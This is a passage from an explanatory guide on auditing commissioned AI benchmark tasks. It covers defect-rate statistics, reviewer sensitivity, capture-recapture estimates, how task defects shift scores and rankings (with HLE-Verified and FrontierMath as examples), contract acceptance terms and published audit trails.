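If reviewers check 50 tasks from a large delivery and find nothing wrong, the defect rate could still be well above zero. When a share *p* of the tasks is defective, the probability of drawing 50 sound ones is (1 − *p*)^50. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 6%, so the buyer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

The *rule of three* gives the same limit without a calculator, which is 3 divided by the number of tasks checked. If all 20 tasks in a sample are clean, the limit is about 15%, and lowering it to 1% requires 300 clean tasks. This is the same arithmetic as the earlier estimate of how many failed attempts show that a model rarely solves a task.

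The limit is somewhat lower for a small delivery, because the sample covers much of the delivery. If the institute checks 50 of its 100 tasks and finds them all sound, it can be 95% confident that at most four of the 100 are defective.

### When reviewers miss defects

These calculations assume that the checker recognizes every defective task they examine. A factory inspector with a gauge comes close to doing so, but FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught only about one fault in eight.

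If reviewers never raise false alarms, the true defect rate is the observed rate divided by reviewer sensitivity. If reviewers catch 40% of defects and find defects in 5% of tasks, the true rate is 12.5%. The same division applies to the rule of three, so with these reviewers, finding no defects in a sample of 50 puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 15% instead of 6%.

Low sensitivity also makes the sampling plan accept more bad deliveries. With perfect reviewers, the institute accepts a delivery with 20 defective tasks 8% of the time. With reviewers who catch 40% of defects, it accepts the same delivery 79% of the time, because a typical sample of 30 contains six defective tasks and the reviewers notice only two or three. A buyer can lower the acceptance number or check more tasks, but better reviewing usually helps more.

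False alarms push the estimate the other way. If reviewers also wrongly reject a share *f* of the sound tasks, the true rate is

(observed rate − *f*) / (sensitivity − *f*)

If reviewers flag 5% of tasks, catch 40% of defective ones and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones, the estimated defect rate is 0.03/0.38, or about 8%. Having a second expert confirm each defect removes most false alarms, so the simpler formula then works.

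Published figures for sensitivity mostly concern AI reviewers. Wang and colleagues tested their AI auditor on 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had repaired without seeing the auditor's findings. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 if partly correct descriptions count. On two science tests, it caught 15 of 24 faults and 10 of 12. With so few faults, each detection rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. People had already found all of these faults, and the auditor may do worse on faults that people tend to overlook.

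### Planting known defects

A buyer can measure its own reviewers' sensitivity by giving them some tasks that it knows to be defective.

1. The buyer takes, say, 20 tasks that several experts have already attempted and found sound.
2. It damages each one in a realistic way. It might delete a fact the solver needs, change an answer key, make a test demand one particular function name, or remove a test so that incomplete work passes.
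3. It mixes these tasks into the ones awaiting review, without telling the reviewers which they are or how many there are.
4. It counts a planted defect as found only if the reviewer names the actual fault.
5. It removes the damaged tasks afterwards, so that they don't end up in the test.

If the reviewers find 8 of the 20 planted defects, their sensitivity is about 40%, but the sample is so small that it could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. An observed defect rate of 5% would then mean a true rate between about 8% and 23%. With 100 planted defects and the same detection rate, that range would narrow to between about 10% and 16%. A buyer that reviews tasks regularly can pool the results of several rounds if the reviewers and their instructions stay the same.

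The estimate is right only if planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones, and they are usually easier to find. Deleting a sentence from a ticket may leave a visible gap, whereas the hotel engineer never wrote the commission rule down at all. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted defects but only 30% of the natural ones, the buyer will estimate half the true defect rate. Putting real faults from earlier deliveries back into the tasks they came from gives a fairer test.

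### Comparing two reviewers

In the other method, two reviewers check the same tasks separately, and the buyer compares their lists of defects to estimate the total number, without having to plant any. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists.

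| | Other reviewer found it | Other reviewer missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer found it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| One reviewer missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The reviewer with the shorter list found 24 defects, including 18 of the other reviewer's 30, which suggests that this reviewer catches 60% of defects. If 24 defects are 60% of the total, the total is 40. The buyer can get the same figure by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap (30 × 24 / 18 = 40). The two lists together contain 36 different defects, so about four remain undetected.

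This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers examined the same tasks, and every defect they reported is real.
- The buyer matched the lists by fault, since two reviewers can flag one task for different reasons.
- Neither reviewer's findings influenced the other's.
- A defect that one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find than any other defect.

The last assumption almost always fails, because some defects are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose a large delivery has 20 obvious defects and 50 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds all 20 obvious defects and 10 subtle ones, and two of the subtle ones are on both lists. The estimate is 30 × 30 / 22, or about 41 defects, which implies that the reviewers missed three when they actually missed 32. The buyer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

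The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks mainly at answer keys and the other at software, their lists will hardly overlap, even if both reviewers are thorough, and the formula will greatly overstate the total. In the earlier Cohen's kappa example, the two reviewers each flagged five tasks and agreed on one. If all nine flagged tasks were defective, the formula would give a total of 25, but an estimate based on an overlap of one task is little better than a guess.

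A human expert and an AI reviewer make a useful pair because they are less likely to overlook the same things than two people with the same training. Both may still miss violations of an unwritten convention, and the buyer can test for this by planting some.

### What the remaining defects do to scores

Some defects will get past any affordable review. How much they matter depends on whether the buyer wants to report a level ("this system completes 76% of the tasks"), apply a threshold ("systems above 80% need extra safeguards") or rank systems.

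Faulty tasks affect absolute scores the most. Epoch AI found that all scores were higher after it corrected FrontierMath. Zhai and colleagues report that models typically scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on HLE-Verified, the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, than on the original. The table gives the results for five of the models they tested on questions without images.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
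| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Some of these gains may be overstated, because AI models proposed some of the repairs and may have moved the revised keys towards answers that models tend to give. But every model's score on the changed questions at least doubled, which is hard to explain if most of the original questions were sound.

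Defects also distort measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

A buyer who knows the maximum number of defective tasks can work out how much they could affect a system's measured success rate. Suppose a system passes 76 of 100 tasks, and at most five are defective. If it passed five defective tasks, it completed 71 of the 95 sound ones, or 75%. If it failed all five, it completed 76 of 95, or 80%. Having only 100 tasks adds the usual margin of error. The buyer can say with some confidence that the system is above a threshold of 70%, but not whether it reaches 80%.

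Whether an understated or an overstated score is worse depends on what the threshold is for. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as finding security holes, an understated score could lead a developer to release a system without the safeguards it needs. An overstated score is worse when a company is deciding whether to let a system work unsupervised. The buyer should look hardest for defects that would cause the worse error.

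### Why rankings are sturdier, and when they aren't

Defects can make scores badly wrong without changing the ranking, because many defects lower every system's score by a similar amount. In the HLE-Verified results, the models stayed in the same order on the whole exam. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten older data sets. In ImageNet, the standard picture collection, at least 6% of the labels checked were wrong, but removing or correcting them did not change the ranking of the models.

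The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues from such results, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, that scores rarely carry over from one data set to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web pictures, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could otherwise. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

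Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a benchmark that ranks systems to a compass, and one that shows a system is ready for use to a certificate. It cites a 2019 study that collected new test pictures for ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. People who defend benchmarks tend to be defending their use as a compass, while critics attack their use as a certificate. Regulators need the certificate most, because they often have to decide before a system is in use, whereas a company can at least try the system on a small scale before relying on it.

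If a buyer only wants a ranking, extra checking may be a poor use of money. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when the people who label test data are unreliable, it is best to collect just one label per item. Suppose, for illustration, that each yes-or-no label is wrong 20% of the time and the buyer can afford 300 labels. With one label on each of 300 items, a real gap of 10 points between two systems shrinks to 6. With a majority vote of three labels on each of 100 items, the gap shrinks only to about 8, but the margin of error is 1.7 times as large, so the 300-item test is better at showing which system is ahead.

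This result applies poorly to commissioned tasks because it concerns random mistakes in cheap labels. A commissioned task can cost $1,000 to write, and its defects aren't random, since a wrong answer key or a hidden function name can favour particular systems.

Defective tasks can also reverse a ranking when the leading systems have similar scores. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have wrong keys. One system completes 88 of the 90 sound tasks and another completes 85, but the second also matches five of the wrong keys while the first matches none. The worse system then wins by 90 to 88. Something like this may explain DeepSeek-R1's jump from third lowest to second on GSM8K. If the second system had completed only 60 of the sound tasks, the ten defective tasks could not have reversed the order.

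If *k* of *N* tasks are defective, they can change the gap between two systems by at most *k*/*N*. So if up to 5% of the tasks are defective, a system that leads by more than five percentage points also leads on the sound tasks, but one with a smaller lead may not. This is the worst case, and most rankings change less than it suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task that Wang and colleagues' auditor had flagged left the top three systems in place, but others moved by as many as eight places. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places.

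Hardt points out two further problems with ranking language models. First, nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. Training every model on the same preparation material before the test would correct for this, but an outside evaluator can rarely do that with a company's closed model. Second, when popular tests combine many tasks into one ranking, adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which appeared with his new book on the subject.

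### Why reviewing only failures inflates scores

When a system does worse than expected, people look for faults in the tasks it failed. This finds work that the grader wrongly rejected, but none that it wrongly accepted, so every correction raises the score.

Suppose a system truly completes 50 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails eight of those and wrongly passes eight others. The errors cancel out, so the score is correct at 50%. The institute then reviews only the 50 failures, finds the eight false fails and corrects them. Each correction is right, but the score rises to 58%, which is eight points too high. If the institute had deleted the eight tasks instead, the score would have been 50 out of 92, or 54%, which is also too high.

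If the institute reviews only one system's failures, that system will probably gain more from the corrections than its competitors. A developer that audits a test because its own model did badly has this advantage even if it is honest.

To avoid the bias, reviewers should check passes as well as failures, ideally without knowing which are which. If the institute can read only 25 of the 50 passes and finds four false ones, it should estimate that all 50 contain about eight. Every correction to a task should apply to every system's score.

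Wang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a system's score by excluding only the flagged tasks it fails. They therefore published the evidence for every finding and reported how rankings change under fixed exclusion rules, instead of offering their own cleaned leaderboard. A buyer should likewise decide which faults justify removing a task before seeing which systems failed it.

### Writing the checks into the order

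A buyer who decides on the acceptance rule after reading the tasks will end up arguing with the vendor about what the order meant. The institute could put terms like these in its contract:

| Subject | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Defect | The solver lacks something the task requires, the key or grader is wrong, or the work falls outside the agreed blueprint |
| Checks on every task | The reference solution passes, an empty solution fails, and the vendor supplies the results of its own trials |
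| Sample | The institute draws 30 of the 100 tasks after delivery, and independent experts attempt them without seeing the answers |
| Refusal | More than three confirmed defects |
| Disputes | An expert whom both sides have named in advance decides |
| Payment | Half on delivery and half on acceptance |
| Replacement | The vendor replaces defective tasks free of charge for a year |
| Access | The vendor lists every person and company that has seen the tasks or answers, and updates the list |

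Holding back part of the payment gives the vendor a reason to find defects before the institute does. A small vendor that has already paid its authors may not be able to afford to have the full payment held back.

After a refusal, the vendor should recheck all 100 tasks, not just the 30 in the sample, and list what it changed. The institute should then draw a new sample. Without the list, a vendor could resubmit the same tasks until a sample happened to pass. A delivery with 20 defective tasks has an 8% chance of acceptance each time, so a vendor that submitted it up to five times unchanged would have about a one-in-three chance of getting it accepted.

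Replacement tasks need the same checks as the originals and should match them in kind and approximate difficulty. If a vendor replaces a flawed task about an intermittent fault with a sound one about a wrong calculation, the delivery no longer has the mix of tasks set out in the blueprint. If reviewers find the same mistake in several tasks, the institute should ask the vendor to search the whole delivery for it.

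FrontierMath shows why the contract should cover access and disclosure. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, so it could test models on problems no developer had solutions to. But Epoch could not publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have told them more, and promised to disclose funding and access from the outset. An evaluator can avoid this by insisting, before it signs, on the right to say who paid for a test and who can see it.

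### After the tasks are in use

People will find more defects once they start using the test, so it needs version numbers. Gemini 3 Pro scores eight points higher on HLE-Verified than on the original exam, so if a developer compares a new model's score on HLE-Verified with an older model's score on the original, some of the difference may come from the change in the exam. After a revision, the evaluator should either rerun the older systems or state that the scores are not comparable.

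Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available alongside the second and publishes the number of problems it corrected and removed. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, each data set's name includes a date and whether its problems are public or private, so readers can tell which set a score refers to. Epoch AI also posted its warning about fatal errors a month before the corrected version was ready. If an evaluator waits for the final count before warning people, they will keep relying on scores it knows are wrong.

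Tasks should also be reviewed again as models improve, because defects account for a growing share of the remaining failures. If five defective tasks remain in a test of 100 and the best system fails only 10, defects may cause half of its failures. Better models are also better reviewers, as the FrontierMath audit showed. The buyer could schedule a review once a year, or whenever the best system's failures fall to about twice the estimated number of remaining defects.

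### Checklists and audit trails

A buyer can start from the checklist in *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). Its 46 criteria come from published work and from interviews with more than 20 people who make, use or regulate AI systems. They cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, including whether its makers defined the tested ability, involved experts in the field, reported human and random performance, and gave users a way to report problems. A benchmark scores between 0 and 15 points on each criterion, and an average of 10 indicates a reasonably good benchmark.

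Two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks. The average score for implementation was only 6.2. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0, although developers often report the two side by side as if they were equally good.

BetterBench mostly checks how people built and documented a test, not whether its answers are right. The reviewers did not solve the tasks again, so a well-documented test could score highly even if its answer key were full of errors. Reuel and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum and leave it to experts in each field to judge whether a test measures the intended ability. They designed it for public benchmarks, so a private test can't meet the criteria that ask for open data, but most of the others apply just as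 well. The paper also recommends version numbers but doesn't award points for them.

In an article accepted for publication by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which is closer to what a buyer of commissioned tasks needs. Anyone who publishes a score would also publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, they would give a second score for that part. The audit trail would accompany every score, whereas BetterBench rates the test once.

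Ganhotra wants the rule to also cover companies' internal tests, which are often commissioned. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It did not say what the test contained or how it was checked, so readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than the effect of any defects in the test.

The institute could keep its tasks secret and still publish an audit trail with its score. With invented numbers, it might read:

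- **Version:** Version 2, with 100 tasks. The vendor has replaced six and repaired four since version 1.
- **Review:** Experts attempted 30 tasks from version 1 without the answers and confirmed two defects. They had also found 12 of 20 planted defects, so an estimated 11% of version 1 was defective.
- **Hidden requirements:** Reviewers found four tests that demanded unstated details. The vendor added two of these details to the instructions and loosened the other two tests.
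- **Access:** The vendor, its authors and the reviewers have seen the answers. No AI developer has, as far as the institute knows.
- **Scores:** The system passed 76% of all the tasks, and 80% of the 30 that experts had attempted and, where necessary, corrected.
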